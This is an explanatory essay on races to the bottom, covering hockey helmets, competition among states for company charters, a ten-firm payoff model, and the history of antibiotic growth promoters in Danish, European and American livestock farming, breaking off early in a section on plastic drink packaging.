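# Races to the bottom in technology and industry, and how some of them ended

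## What a race to the bottom is and how to recognise one

A race to the bottom is a competition in which each party gains by lowering a standard, but the parties or the public end up worse off when they all do so. The parties may be firms that save money by spending less on safety or waste disposal, or governments that attract business by cutting taxes and loosening rules. Economists usually analyse such races as versions of the prisoner's dilemma, in which each party does better by defecting, whatever the others do, but all end up worse off than if they had all cooperated.

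Ice hockey is a small example. In 1969 Teddy Green of the Boston Bruins suffered a brain injury when he was hit with a stick, and Newsweek looked into why professionals still played without helmets. Many players believed a helmet would put them at a disadvantage, others feared ridicule, and the Chicago star Bobby Hull blamed vanity. One player said it was foolish not to wear a helmet, but he didn't "because the other guys don't". He added that if the league made helmets compulsory, everybody would comply and nobody would mind. The economist Thomas Schelling opened *Hockey Helmets, Concealed Weapons, and Daylight Saving* (1973) with these remarks. Green's team-mate Don Awrey had sworn after the injury to wear a helmet from then on, but Schelling noted that Boston's television viewers knew he did not.

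A hockey player without a helmet may see and hear a little better, which helps his team. Once the opponents take off their helmets too, the advantage disappears and everyone is more likely to be injured.

People who retell the story often add that the players would have voted for a rule, but there is little evidence for this. A columnist in the Taipei Times (2005) wrote that players almost always favour a helmet rule in secret ballots, but cited no ballot, and Schelling had only the one player's word. *NHLers Oppose Mandatory Helmet Rule*, a fan-site post by Danny Gray, describes resistance to helmets. The National Hockey League adopted a helmet rule in August 1979. It bound only players who signed a first professional contract after 1 June of that year, and older players could sign a waiver, according to Hockey Blog In Canada's *Waiving Off Safety* (2020). The league and the players' union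 said that 70 per cent of players already wore helmets by then.

Some players did wear helmets, which nobody would have done in a strict prisoner's dilemma, so the dilemma cannot be the whole explanation. Players may have differed in how much they valued safety. Schelling also describes choices in which each person's preference depends on how many others share it, and "the other guys don't" fits that description fairly well. Such a group has two stable outcomes: either everyone wears a helmet or no one does. Once enough players switch, the rest follow without being forced. A true dilemma is harder to end, because restraint collapses as soon as enforcement stops.

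### From company charters to a general term

The term has its roots in American company law, going back to the *Dissent of Justice Louis Brandeis* (1933) in Liggett v. Lee, a Supreme Court case about a Florida law that charged chain stores a higher licence fee per shop as the chain grew. Justice Owen Roberts, writing for the majority, struck down the part that raised the fee when a chain's shops were in more than one county. Brandeis would have upheld the law, and to explain why a state might fear large corporations, he described how they had grown so large.

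For much of the nineteenth century, American states limited how much capital a company could have and what it could do. New York capped business corporations at $2 million until 1881 and $5 million until 1890. New Jersey then offered easier terms. It was the first state to give corporations a general power to own shares in other corporations, and it let them incorporate there while doing all their business elsewhere. Companies began to leave New York, which loosened its own law in 1890. In 1892 its governor approved a special charter for General Electric on the ground that the company would otherwise get one from New Jersey. New York revised its law again later that year and in 1901. New Jersey still stayed ahead, chartering 1,336 corporations with more than $2 billion of total authorised capital in the first seven months of 1899.

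In Brandeis's account, the large industrial states gave up their limits on companies because they had concluded that the limits were futile, not that they were undesirable. A company that disliked the limits could incorporate in another state and carry on as before. This is an early description of leakage, the movement of a restricted activity to places or firms that the rule does not reach. Smaller states wanted the revenue from charters, and "the race was one not of diligence but of laxity," Brandeis wrote. The larger states gave way so as not to lose all of their own charter revenue.

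Brandeis wrote of a race of "laxity", though many accounts credit him with the phrase "race to the bottom". William Cary, a law professor, took up the image in a 1974 Yale Law Journal article about Delaware, which had become the favoured legal home of large American companies. He argued for national standards of corporate governance. Legal scholars still disagree about whether the competition Delaware faces raises or lowers standards, and Roe (2003) argues in *Delaware's Competition* that the state's chief rival is the federal government. People now use the term well beyond company law and apply it to firms as readily as to governments.

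### A model with ten firms

A small model shows what the hockey players and the states have in common. Each firm either keeps a standard or lowers it. Let $c_i$ be 1 if firm $i$ lowers the standard and 0 if it does not, let $\bar{c}$ be the share of firms that lower it, and let $k$ be their number. The change in firm $i$'s profit is

$$b(c_i - \bar{c}) - hk$$

Here $b$ is the competitive gain, the business a firm takes from rivals by undercutting them, and $h$ is the harm each lowering does to every firm in the industry, including the one responsible. The harm might be damage to a shared reputation or to a resource they all use.

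Suppose there are ten firms, with $b = 10$ and $h = 1$. A firm that lowers its standard raises $c_i$ by 1 and the industry's average by one-tenth, so it wins 10 × 0.9 = 9 from its rivals. It also suffers 1 from the harm it causes. Its net gain is 8, however many other firms have already lowered theirs.

| Firms that lower the standard | Profit change for each firm that lowers it | Profit change for each firm that keeps it |
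|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | +8 | −2 |
| 4 | +2 | −8 |
| 5 | 0 | −10 |
| 9 | −8 | −18 |
| 10 | −10 | – |

Each defection brings 8 to the firm that makes it and costs each of the other nine 2, so the industry as a whole loses 10 every time. One firm's competitive gains are the others' losses, so only the harm remains in the total. The first firm to defect gains 8, but by the time five have defected that gain has gone, and when all ten have, each is 10 worse off than at the start. Even then, no firm gains by going back alone, since it would fall from −10 to −18.

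A penalty ends the race if its expected value, the chance of detection multiplied by the fine, is above 8. Inspectors have to catch more than one offender in five if the fine is 40, and more than four in five if it is 10. If the penalty is high enough, no firm lowers the standard or pays a fine, and each is 10 better off than in the race. All ten firms would vote for that rule, and they would still be better off if each had to contribute 5 towards the inspectors. A voluntary pledge, which no outside body can enforce, doesn't change the gain of 8 from lowering the standard.

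Schelling asked how small a group could hold back and still do better than if no one did. In this example the answer is six. If six firms keep the standard and four lower it, the six lose 8 each instead of 10, although the four outsiders gain 2 each and any of the six would gain by leaving. If only four firms held back, they would lose 12 each, which is worse than having no agreement. A binding rule that covers too few competitors also leaves the firms under it worse off than no rule would, so they have good reason to demand that lawmakers extend or repeal it. Schelling's own example was whaling. If enough ships hunt without limit, the ships that observe a quota cannot benefit from it, however many of them there are.

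### When the public bears the harm

If the harm falls on people outside the industry instead, the term $hk$ disappears from the firms' accounts, but the harm still occurs. A firm that lowers its standard gains 9 because it no longer bears any of the damage, and when all ten do it, each is back where it started. If every defection does the same total harm as before, the public is 100 worse off. Economists call such a cost an externality, which is a cost or benefit that falls on people who had no part in the decision.

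A rule was worth 10 to each firm when the firms bore the harm themselves. Now that the public bears it, a rule is worth nothing to the average firm and brings inspections and paperwork. Firms also tend to keep part of what they save by cutting a standard. If each keeps 2 after competition has passed the rest on to customers, every firm is 2 better off when all of them cut the standard. An effective rule would take that 2 away, so the whole industry has a common interest in opposing it. The expected penalty must now exceed 11 to deter a firm from cutting the standard.

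A firm that keeps the standard, perhaps because its customers insist on it, is an exception. It loses 9 when its nine rivals drop theirs, so it would welcome a rule that binds them. An industry's stance on regulation is therefore only a rough clue to who bears the harm, and a single firm's stance is even less reliable.

### Three situations that look similar

Ordinary price competition has almost the same payoffs as a race to the bottom. Each shop gains by cutting its price, but when they all do, they all earn less. However, customers gain what the shops lose, and the shops haven't lowered any standard. Schelling warns in a footnote that when people escape a dilemma, that solves their problem, "not necessarily ours". Conspirators who organise a monopoly have escaped a dilemma, and so have racketeers who enforce a code of silence. The existence of a dilemma among firms is therefore not enough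 to show that the public should want them to escape it.

It can be hard to tell a race to the bottom from ordinary price competition. In 2003, when British supermarkets were cutting the price of bananas, Alistair Smith of the campaign group Banana Link accused them of leading a race to the bottom, saying that growers were responding by cutting jobs and giving less attention to social and environmental agreements. If he was right, the low price depended partly on lower standards on the plantations, which shoppers could not see.

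The Taipei Times columnist suggests another test, which is whether the reward depends on absolute or relative performance. A baker who makes better bread gives customers better bread, whatever other bakers do. Hockey teams compete for a limited number of wins. The columnist's other example is families who bid for houses near good schools. When they all spend more, house prices rise and half of all children still attend schools in the bottom half.

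A factory with no competitors may still dump waste in a river because dumping is cheap. In the model, its $b$ is zero and it keeps the money it saves. A polluter that would carry on even if every competitor stopped is not in a race, and a rule for that polluter alone is enough. If it would stop when its competitors did, it is under competitive pressure, and the rule needs to cover them as well. In real industries, firms often have both motives, and it can be very hard to say how much of the damage comes from competition.

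Some races happen only because competitors wrongly believe that lowering the standard gives them an advantage. Suppose the managers of all ten firms believe that $b$ is 10 when it is zero. Each lowers the standard, takes no business from anyone, and costs itself and every other firm 1. Accurate information would end this race without any fines. Hockey may have been partly such a case, since Newsweek reported what players believed about helmets but did not measure how bareheaded teams performed. Requiring helmets would also have helped with the ridicule because, as Schelling points out, nobody thinks a baseball player timid for wearing the batting helmet that the league requires.

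Firms sometimes lower a standard because they wrongly believe that keeping it would lose them business. Outsiders can't distinguish this from a real race by watching the firms, because they behave the same way in both cases. The most useful evidence is what happened to a competitor that kept the standard while others dropped it. If it lost no business, the competitive pressure was probably weaker than everyone supposed.

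### The objection from imperfect competition

The idea of a race to the bottom easily turns into fatalism, and the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz attacks it for this in *Moloch Hasn't Won*. The essay answers Scott Alexander's "Meditations on Moloch", which uses an ancient god's name for the forces that make competitors sacrifice whatever they value to keep up. Alexander gives fourteen examples of such traps. Elsewhere he imagines coffee growers who discover a pesticide that raises yields but makes customers ill, and who use it because the customers do not know.

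Mowshowitz finds that most of the examples never reach the bottom. Poison does not keep turning up in coffee, local governments regularly pass rules that businesses dislike, and most communities get most people to do their share. Mowshowitz argues that the prediction of a race to the bottom rests on perfect competition, an idealised market with many buyers and sellers, identical products, full information, and free entry and exit. In such a market, price falls to the cost of producing one more unit, and a firm that spends anything extra on a standard goes under. The sequel, *Perfect Competition*, argues that if even one of these conditions fails, price need not fall that far. Almost every real firm has some customers who would stay if it charged slightly more, so it has some money to spend on maintaining standards.

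This is a strong argument against the view that every standard must eventually go, and hockey supports it, since many players wore helmets before they had to. The argument is weaker against the ten-firm model, because the firms in it were never close to bankruptcy. They could all afford the standard, but each dropped it to gain 8, which even a firm with comfortable profits may want.

The counterexamples also don't show what prevented the bad outcome. Food-safety law, fear of lawsuits or a brand's concern for its reputation may have kept poison out of coffee. Any of these would have changed the payoffs. Mowshowitz also notes that players who meet repeatedly often manage to cooperate, which this single-round model leaves out. To cooperate in this way, each player must be able to see what the others did last time. The essay ends with the question of how good outcomes come about, so it may be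 better read as a call to study remedies than as a denial that races occur.

In *Perfect Competition*, Mowshowitz accepts that some markets come close to perfect competition and that in a few, such as ride-hailing apps and at times airlines, the pressure is even harsher. Too many firms in those markets have spent heavily to enter in the hope of later profits, and they cannot easily leave.

Nintil's *Slaying Alexander's Moloch* argues instead that people are not wholly selfish, and that even assuming 95 per cent selfishness rather than 100 improves the outlook. If 95 per cent selfishness means that a firm counts one-twentieth of its rivals' losses as its own, each of the ten firms would subtract only 0.9 from its gain of 8. It would have to count nearly half of those losses before it held back.

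The objection is right only that claims of a race to the bottom need evidence. Anyone who says competition forced a standard down should be able to show that a competitor would have lost something by keeping it, and roughly how much.

### Four questions to put to a case

A competitor's gain from lowering the standard is $b$ in the model, minus any harm the competitor does to itself. Evidence of this gain is fairly good for company charters, because New York could count the corporations that went to New Jersey. For helmets, there is little evidence beyond the players' own opinions.

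If a race to the bottom harms the competitors themselves, some of them will probably ask for a rule, and the main difficulty is organising one. If it harms customers, neighbours or people not yet born, the pressure for a rule has to come from outside the industry, which is likely to resist.

The fine needed to deter a violation depends on how likely it is to be detected. The referee and spectators can see whether a player is wearing a helmet. Schelling contrasts snow tyres, which anyone can see in a car park, with tow chains, which may be out of sight. Pollution of a public pond is harder still to police, since someone who has not polluted it may be unable to prove it. Inspectors sometimes know only that the pond is dirty and cannot tell whom to fine.

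A rule's effect depends partly on who lies outside its reach. The hockey league had authority over all its players but chose to exempt veterans from its helmet rule. That gap closed as they retired, and by 1989 a player without a helmet was an unusual sight, according to The Hockey News' *Helmet Holdouts*. New York had no authority over New Jersey, and more companies could leave New York each year that it kept its stricter law.

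## Antibiotics in farming and the rules that cut their use

In the 1940s researchers found that farm animals grew faster if their feed contained small amounts of antibiotic. By the 1970s farmers in the United States and Europe commonly gave healthy animals these low doses, known as growth promoters. The practice made meat slightly cheaper to produce, but it also favoured bacteria that the drugs could no longer kill, some of which infect people. Most of the harm falls on patients, so farmers had little reason of their own to ask for a rule against it.

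### How resistance builds up and reaches people

The gut of a chicken or pig is full of bacteria that compete for food. A few of them may carry a gene that helps them survive an antibiotic. If every meal contains a low dose of the drug, the vulnerable bacteria die or grow slowly and the resistant ones take their place. Many resistance genes are on plasmids, small loops of DNA that bacteria can copy and pass to one another. A single plasmid may carry resistance to several drugs, so feeding animals one antibiotic can make their bacteria resistant to others.

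*Reduced Antibiotic Use in Livestock*, by the journalist Sharon Levy (2014), describes an experiment that Stuart Levy, a microbiologist at Tufts University, ran on a small farm in 1974. Resistant bacteria soon dominated the guts of chickens fed the antibiotic oxytetracycline. Within six months, resistant bacteria also made up more than 80 per cent of the intestinal microbes of the people living on the farm. Six months after the drug came out of the feed, most of the workers no longer carried them.

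People can also pick up resistant bacteria from contaminated meat or manure, and then infect one another. A particular infection is hard to trace back to a growth promoter. According to *Economics of Antibiotic Use in U.S. Livestock Production*, a US Department of Agriculture report (Sneeringer, MacDonald and colleagues, 2015), researchers have to show that the low doses made resistance spread in animals, find the resistant bacteria in those animals or their meat, trace the bacteria to people, and then diagnose the disease they cause. Some studies have traced infections to animals, but with caveats and inconsistencies.

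From the 1960s European countries banned growth promoters that doctors also used, but the bans covered specific drugs and left out their chemical relatives. Avoparcin, a well-documented example, is related to vancomycin, which doctors keep as a last resort for life-threatening infections, and bacteria that resist one tend to resist the other. European farmers used avoparcin widely from the 1970s. In 1995 Frank Aarestrup, a young Danish veterinarian, reported that 80 per cent of the chickens sampled on conventional farms carried vancomycin-resistant bacteria. None of the chickens from organic farms, which used no growth promoters, carried them.

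The bacteria were mainly enterococci, which live in the gut and can cause serious infections in hospital patients who are already weak. In 1997 Dutch researchers found vancomycin-resistant enterococci in 20 per cent of the meat-eaters they tested and in none of the long-term vegetarians. American farmers never had permission to use avoparcin, yet resistant enterococci infect about 20,000 American hospital patients a year and kill 1,300 of them, according to Sharon Levy. Heavy use of vancomycin in hospitals contributed to those infections. Farms were therefore not the only source of resistant enterococci, but they do seem to have spread them to healthy people, since in the 1990s the bacteria were much more common among ordinary Europeans than among ordinary Americans.

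A farmer who gave up avoparcin might have protected the household from resistant bacteria in the farm's own animals, as the 1974 experiment suggests, but not from those in other farms or hospitals. Vancomycin would have become less effective almost as quickly. The farmer also couldn't expect a better price, since shoppers cannot tell from a pork chop what the pig ate. The farmer would therefore have borne the whole loss from giving up the drug, while everyone shared the benefit of slightly slower resistance.

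### How much the drugs were worth to a farm

Growth promoters seem to work by suppressing gut bacteria that would otherwise take some of the nutrients in the feed, so an animal needs less feed to reach the same weight. Sneeringer and colleagues estimated that they raise a farm's productivity by 1 to 3 per cent, though the margin of error included no gain.

Trials on chickens point to a small effect too. Researchers employed by Perdue Farms, a large American chicken company, compared birds with and without growth promoters at two sites and published the results in 2002. Without the drugs, mortality was 0.14 percentage points higher at one site and 0.2 at the other. The untreated birds also needed up to 0.016 pounds more feed for every pound they gained, a difference of roughly 0.8 per cent, since a chicken eats about two pounds of feed per pound of growth. In *Growth Promoting Antibiotics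 in Food Animal Production* (2007), Jay Graham, John Boland and Ellen Silbergeld used these results to calculate that growth promoters lost the company just under one cent per chicken, because the drugs cost more than the extra meat and saved feed were worth.

The best estimate of the cost for pigs comes from Denmark, which stopped using growth promoters at the end of the 1990s. In *Impacts of antimicrobial growth promoter termination in Denmark* (2003), a World Health Organization expert panel estimated that stopping cost farmers about €1 per pig, or just over 1 per cent of the cost of production. The estimate excludes the cost of changes to buildings and routines, which may have been expensive for some farms. The panel found no net cost for chickens.

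Sneeringer (2015), in *Restrictions on Antibiotic Use for Production Purposes in U.S. Livestock Industries*, gives the value of small savings at large scale as a reason why companies kept using antibiotics despite their small effect. American chicken companies spent about 29 cents on feed per pound of live bird in 2011, so a 1 per cent saving was worth about 0.3 cents a pound, which adds up for a company that raises millions of birds.

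Little of the gain stayed with farmers. The first to adopt growth promoters could make extra profit, but as others followed, output rose and prices fell, and farmers who didn't use them had to sell at the lower price too. In the ten-firm model, competition also passes most of the savings on to customers. Sneeringer modelled a complete end to the use of antibiotics for growth on American farms and found that wholesale pork and chicken prices would rise by just under 0.8 per cent, output would fall by less than half of 1 per cent, and total revenue would rise slightly. Farms that had never used the drugs would sell more, while former users would have higher costs and produce about 1.5 per cent less.

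On these figures, pig farmers had only a weak competitive reason to use the drugs, and modern chicken farmers may have had almost none. The reason was probably stronger at the start. Sneeringer notes that the drugs seemed to do more in the 1970s and 1980s, before breeding, housing, feed and sanitation improved. If so, farmers who kept using them were partly responding to an advantage that had largely gone. Some poultry scientists still give the drugs more credit. The review *Avian Pathogenic Escherichia coli and Clostridium perfringens* attributes the American industry's success over recent decades largely to growth promoters. That may be true of the earlier decades but not of a well-run farm today.

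Farmers also kept using antibiotics because they feared disease, and a low dose in the feed can prevent infections. Chicken farmers can afford few losses. *Ratchet effect in veterinary antibiotic use by contract farmers*, a study of Chinese farmers who raise chickens under contract, puts the average gross profit at 2.4 yuan on a bird that sells for 21.5. If 11 per cent of a flock dies just before delivery, the profit is gone. A farmer may well see antibiotics as cheap insurance against such a loss, even if they barely affect growth on average.

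Many American chicken farmers did not choose whether to use antibiotics, because large companies called integrators supply the feed and decide what goes into it. When the Department of Agriculture surveyed chicken growers in 2011, 32 per cent did not know whether their healthy birds were getting antibiotics. In Denmark, many vets earned as much as a third of their income by selling antibiotics to the farmers they advised, and Aarestrup found that this was driving up the preventive use of tetracyclines. Antibiotics also let farmers keep more animals in the same space, so a farmer who gave up the drugs might have to change the barn as well as the feed.

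### Denmark, from the avoparcin ban to the Yellow Card

Denmark began by banning avoparcin, probably in May 1995. WHO gives that month in its chronology, and its sales table shows 24 tonnes of avoparcin in 1994 and none in 1996. Sharon Levy also gives 1995, but *Interventions Aimed at Reducing Antimicrobial Usage and Resistance in Production Animals* (Andersen and Hald, 2017) dates the ban to 1994.

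The ban ended the use of avoparcin but did little to reduce the total use of growth promoters, because farmers mostly switched to other drugs. Danish farmers bought 116 tonnes of growth promoters in 1994 and 106 tonnes in 1996. Over the same two years, their purchases of tylosin, a growth promoter from another family of drugs, rose from 37 tonnes to 68.

The government also limited vets' profits from selling drugs, in rules that took effect in 1994 and 1995. Vets could no longer own a company that distributed prescription medicines, and they could resell drugs to farmers only at a fixed profit. New advisory contracts paired farms with vets who visited regularly and worked on preventing disease. Sales of antibiotics for treating animals fell from 90 tonnes in 1994 to 48 in 1996, though the two figures come from different sources, so the drop may be slightly smaller. Aarestrup, Jensen and colleagues,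 in *Changes in the use of antimicrobials and the effects on productivity*, also name the limit on vets' profits as one of the main reasons pig farms used less.

After Denmark banned virginiamycin in January 1998, its livestock industry gave up the remaining growth promoters voluntarily. The cattle and chicken industries stopped using them in February 1998. Pig farmers stopped giving them to animals over 35 kilograms that same month, and to younger pigs in December 1999. WHO attributes the 1998 decision to consumers' concerns. Denmark's farmers were also unusually well organised. The country had about 13,500 pig farmers, but 95 per cent of their pigs went to two slaughterhouse companies that the farmers jointly owned, which must have made an industry-wide decision much easier to reach and enforce.

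The European Union banned four more growth promoters, including tylosin, in July 1999, and another two that September because they might be toxic to the workers who handled them. By the time the industry stopped giving growth promoters to piglets, the EU had already banned the main ones.

| Year | Growth promoters sold in Denmark (tonnes) | Antibiotics for treating food animals (tonnes) |
|---|---|---|
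| 1994 | 115.8 | 89.9 |
| 1996 | 105.5 | 48.0 |
| 1998 | 49.3 | 57.3 |
| 1999 | 12.3 | 61.9 |
| 2001 | 0.01 | 93.7 |

Total antibiotic use on Danish farms was 54 per cent lower in 2001 than in 1994. All of the reduction came from growth promoters, because the amount used for treatment had returned to its 1994 level. The 2001 figure includes fish farms, while the earlier figures do not. A WHO panel estimated that most Danish pigs and chickens had once eaten antibiotics for most of their lives. By 2001, a pig received them on average for about 8 days of its 170-day life, and a chicken for less than half a day.

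Some of the extra treatment went to newly weaned piglets. After the use of growth promoters ended, more of these piglets had diarrhoea, more died, and the survivors grew more slowly. On about 120 farms that researchers followed, treatment of young pigs rose from 0.8 to 1.5 daily doses per pig each month and was still at that level a year later. Older pigs needed more treatment only for a while. Chickens did well, but their farmers kept treating a gut parasite with ionophores, a class of drugs that doctors do not use.

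In 2000 Denmark set up VetStat, a register of veterinary prescriptions. Each entry gives the drug, the amount, the kind and age of the animals, the type of illness and the farm. Farmers legally need a prescription for antibiotics, so officials can see what nearly every farm uses without sending an inspector.

Aarestrup and colleagues report that antibiotic use on Danish pig farms fell from 100 milligrams per kilogram of pig produced in 1992 to 31 in 1999, but VetStat recorded a rebound to 49 by 2008. Denmark was producing more pigs by then, which explains part of the rise in total tonnes of antibiotic but not the rise per kilogram.

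The Danish government responded in 2010 with the Yellow Card scheme, named after a football referee's warning. It set limits on antibiotic use per pig for piglets, growing pigs and adults. If a farm exceeds its limit over nine months, the authorities can order the owner to use less. In 2013 Denmark added a tax that is higher for broad-spectrum antibiotics, which act on many kinds of bacteria, than for narrower ones and vaccines. Vets who prescribe antibiotics for a whole group of animals with gut or lung infections must also confirm the diagnosis in a laboratory once a year.

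Antibiotic use fell after 2010, and Andersen and Hald mainly credit the Yellow Card scheme. The timing fits, but there was no comparison group of farms outside the scheme, and both researchers had grants from the agency that runs it. Their explanation is still fairly well supported, because the limits applied to the farms that used the most antibiotics and officials already had the data to enforce them.

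### What happened to Danish pork, and to infections

Denmark exports more than 80 per cent of its pork, and many of its foreign rivals could still use growth promoters. When Denmark gave them up alone, it tested how strong the competitive pressure was. Pig production grew from 18.4 million animals in 1992 to 27.1 million in 2008, and the number of pigs the average sow produced for slaughter each year rose from 21 to 25. Mortality rose from 1994, then fell sharply after 2004 to about its 1992 level.

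Farming was improving in other ways over those years, so these figures do not show that the withdrawal cost farmers nothing. WHO's panel cited a model of the Danish economy in which the withdrawal left pig production 1.4 per cent lower than it would otherwise have been. *Letter from Danish Chief Veterinarian to Congress*, published by the Pew Charitable Trusts, says there was no negative impact on production. That claim is too strong, given what happened to the piglets. But an exporter that adopted the stricter standard kept growing, which is good evidence that farmers elsewhere had less to fear than they thought.

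Resistance in animals fell substantially. In Danish pigs, the share of one common enterococcus species resistant to erythromycin, a human drug related to tylosin, fell from 80 per cent in 1997 to under 20 per cent. In chickens, resistance to three growth promoters fell from 60 to 80 per cent to between 5 and 35 per cent. Avoparcin resistance in pigs took longer to fall. It stayed at 15 to 20 per cent after the 1995 ban, probably because the same bacteria also resisted tylosin, and it declined once farmers cut their use of tylosin too.

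There is much less evidence on people. WHO's panel had two small sets of samples from healthy Danes, taken in 1996 and 2002. Resistance to streptogramins, the family that includes virginiamycin, fell from 7 of 24 samples of one enterococcus to none of 19. Erythromycin resistance in another species rose from 8 per cent to 37, perhaps because vets were prescribing more tylosin. Neither set contained any vancomycin-resistant enterococci, so the samples could not show a fall. The evidence from the Netherlands is better, since researchers there found fewer of these bacteria in healthy people within two years of the avoparcin ban.

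People can carry resistant bacteria without falling ill, and the panel says that illness linked to growth-promoter resistance was rare in Denmark both before and after the withdrawal. It says the aim was to stop such cases from emerging. Nobody has shown how many infections the policy prevented. As a side effect, tetracycline resistance increased in salmonella from pigs and people, probably because farmers were treating more sick piglets with the drug. The panel expected this to do little harm because Danish doctors no longer used tetracycline against salmonella.

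A national rule also cannot stop resistant bacteria from arriving from abroad. Danish chickens never received cephalosporins, another family of drugs important in human medicine. Yet in 2012, 36 per cent of Danish chicken samples contained *E. coli* resistant to them, compared with 61 per cent of imported samples. Yvonne Agersø of the Technical University of Denmark and her colleagues found that the bacteria had passed down the generations from the chickens' grandparents. Those birds had come from Scotland, where farmers had treated them with cephalosporins when they were very young.

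### The European ban and the problem of purpose

The European Union banned all remaining antibiotic growth promoters from January 2006. Total antibiotic use in the Netherlands did not fall. *Taxing Meat*, an article on antibiotic resistance, reports that farmers used less for growth and more for "therapeutic" purposes. An inspector who finds a low dose of antibiotic in pig feed cannot easily tell whether the farmer wants faster growth or fewer infections, and the dose often produces some of both. In 2009 the Dutch government decided to halve antibiotic use and began fining farms for overuse. Veterinary use fell by more than half in three years.

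The Dutch fines and the Danish Yellow Card both limit how much antibiotic a farm uses, so officials can enforce them without knowing why a farmer used a drug. Both countries had to track prescriptions first so that officials would know how much each farm used.

Britain has made a similar cut with more help from the industry. A task force run by the Responsible Use of Medicines in Agriculture alliance (RUMA) sets targets for each kind of livestock and reports on progress. Sales of antibiotics for animals in 2025 were 56 per cent below 2014, despite a 2 per cent rise from the year before, according to FarmingUK's *Animal antibiotic sales remain 56% below 2014 levels despite slight rise* (2026). Use in meat poultry was the lowest on record. The antibiotics most important for treating serious human infections made up less than 0.5 per cent of sales for food animals, and resistance in livestock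 was well below past levels.

This is one of the better results for an industry's own targets, but other factors helped. The European ban had ended the use of antibiotics for growth promotion in Britain eight years before the 2014 baseline. A government agency also publishes the sales figures each year, so outsiders can check whether the industry is meeting its targets, and modern farms had little to lose by using fewer antibiotics.

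### The United States

In 1977 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) proposed taking penicillin and tetracyclines out of animal feed. A congressional committee asked for more data, which the agency supplied, but the proposals then stalled for decades. Health and environmental groups petitioned the agency in 1999 and 2005 and sued in 2011. The FDA rejected the petitions, saying that formal proceedings would take too much time and money and that drug companies seemed open to voluntary changes. It withdrew the 1977 proposals in 2011. In 2012 a federal judge ordered it to go ahead with removing the drugs from feed unless manufacturers could prove them safe, and the agency appealed.

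In 2013 the FDA asked drug companies to voluntarily remove growth promotion from the approved uses of antibiotics that are important in human medicine, and to put the use of these drugs in feed and water under a vet's control. The FDA therefore had to persuade the manufacturers, who are far fewer than the farmers. The changes took effect in January 2017, and sales of these antibiotics for farm animals fell by a third between 2016 and 2017.

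Farmers can still use the same drugs to prevent disease. According to Farm Forward, a group that campaigns against factory farming, the FDA said in 2026 that more than 100 antibiotics for use in feed had no defined limit on how long farmers could give them (*The Most Medicated Bird on the Table*, 2026). The United States also has no equivalent of VetStat. It publishes national sales figures, which don't show which farms use the most antibiotics.

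Sales were fairly steady from 2017 until 2024, when they jumped by 16 per cent. That still left them 27 per cent below the 2015 peak, according to the FDA, which warns that sales do not necessarily reflect use. Farm Forward calculated that, relative to the animals' weight, sales since 2016 fell 13 per cent for pigs, 17 per cent for cattle and 55 per cent for chickens, but rose 14 per cent for turkeys, which had a 33 per cent increase in 2024 alone.

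Turkey producers blame the sudden rise in antibiotic use in 2024 on a bacterial skin disease and on infections that follow a respiratory virus. British producers have had the same virus since the 1980s, and they cut antibiotic use in turkeys by 82 per cent between 2014 and 2024. Disease may well explain the 2024 rise, but it cannot explain why antibiotic use in the two countries has diverged so much over a decade.

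### "No antibiotics ever"

Companies that sell chicken did much to reduce antibiotic use in the birds. In 2003 McDonald's announced that it would stop buying meat from animals given antibiotics for growth, but the policy covered only its direct suppliers and drugs used in human medicine. By early 2006 four large chicken producers, including Perdue and Tyson, said they had stopped using antibiotics for growth. All About Feed's *Antibiotics are a money loser in poultry* pointed out at the time that there was no way to verify this.

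Companies later made a stricter promise that they could print on a label. The label lets farmers charge a higher price, which they would not get just by using fewer antibiotics. In a 2012 Consumer Reports survey, over 60 per cent of Americans said they would pay at least five cents a pound more for meat raised without antibiotics, though people do not always spend what they say they would.

"No antibiotics ever" means the birds received no antibiotics of any kind. The weaker promise, "no antibiotics important to human medicine", allows ionophores and other drugs that only animals receive. Chicken producers mainly use ionophores against coccidiosis, a parasitic gut disease. Danish farmers also kept using them for this, so despite Denmark's success, its chickens would not have qualified as "no antibiotics ever".

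Tyson, the largest American chicken producer, adopted the stricter standard for its own brand in 2017 and dropped it for some products in 2023. The company told reporters that the new label reflected "current science". In CIDRAP News' *Tyson to drop 'No Antibiotics Ever' label from some chicken products*, veterinary consultant Gail Hansen said Tyson made the change because it had not found a good enough substitute for ionophores and because keeping treated birds separate from untreated ones was a nuisance.

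The restaurant chain Chick-fil-A had announced its pledge in 2014. It moved to the weaker standard in 2024, citing a shrinking supply of suitable chicken, CNN reported. Tyson's change a few months earlier may have contributed to the shortage and so made Chick-fil-A's pledge harder to keep. The café chain Panera Bread relaxed its policy around the same time. Perdue kept to the stricter standard, so large-scale production without antibiotics was evidently still possible.

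These companies could change their promises just by announcing it, as packaging companies did with their plastic targets. The damage to public health may be small, because the medical case for giving up ionophores was always weaker than the case for the rest of the pledge. Hansen used to be sure that ionophores did not contribute to resistance to human drugs, but has become less certain since researchers at Wageningen University in the Netherlands examined 20 samples of enterococci from poultry. Bacteria with resistance genes for one ionophore also tended to have them for erythromycin, tetracycline and ampicillin, all of which doctors use. Twenty samples are too few to settle the matter, but if larger studies confirm the link, the weaker pledge will protect human medicine less well than its name suggests.

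Neither label covers most American pork, beef or turkey, and campaigners have gone back to the FDA. In June 2026 a coalition of 65 groups petitioned the agency to withdraw its approval for using medically important antibiotics to prevent disease. The coalition also wants the FDA to limit the dosing of whole groups of animals to 21 days in many situations, publish more detailed data, and set reduction targets for each livestock sector. The petition cites government surveys in which more than half of cattle feedlots, and over 30 per cent of the largest ones, used no antibiotics in feed (Wallace, 2026, *Greens' petition targets livestock antibiotic use*). The FDA had not responded by 21 October 2026, according to Farm Forward.

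## Plastic packaging, from voluntary pledges to charges and binding rules

In the late 1940s Americans returned 96 per cent of their soft-drink bottles, and a bottler might refill the same one 20 or 30 times. These figures appear in Conversable Economist's *Was Curbside Recycling the Invention of Beverage Companies* (2012), which summarises research by the historian Bartow Elmore. Refillable glass still held 92 per cent of the American soda market in 1950. By 2010 its share of all drinks containers was below half of 1 per cent, according to Scientific American's *Recycling Report Card*. Most drinks now come in single-use containers, which taxpayers often pay to collect. As with farm antibiotics, most of the harm falls on people outside the industry, but here the harm is easy to see, as litter on beaches.

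### How throwaway containers took over

Until the 1930s, American brewers and soft-drink makers sold all their packaged drinks in refillable glass. The bottlers owned the bottles and valued them so much that in the 1890s they asked Congress for a law against diverting them.

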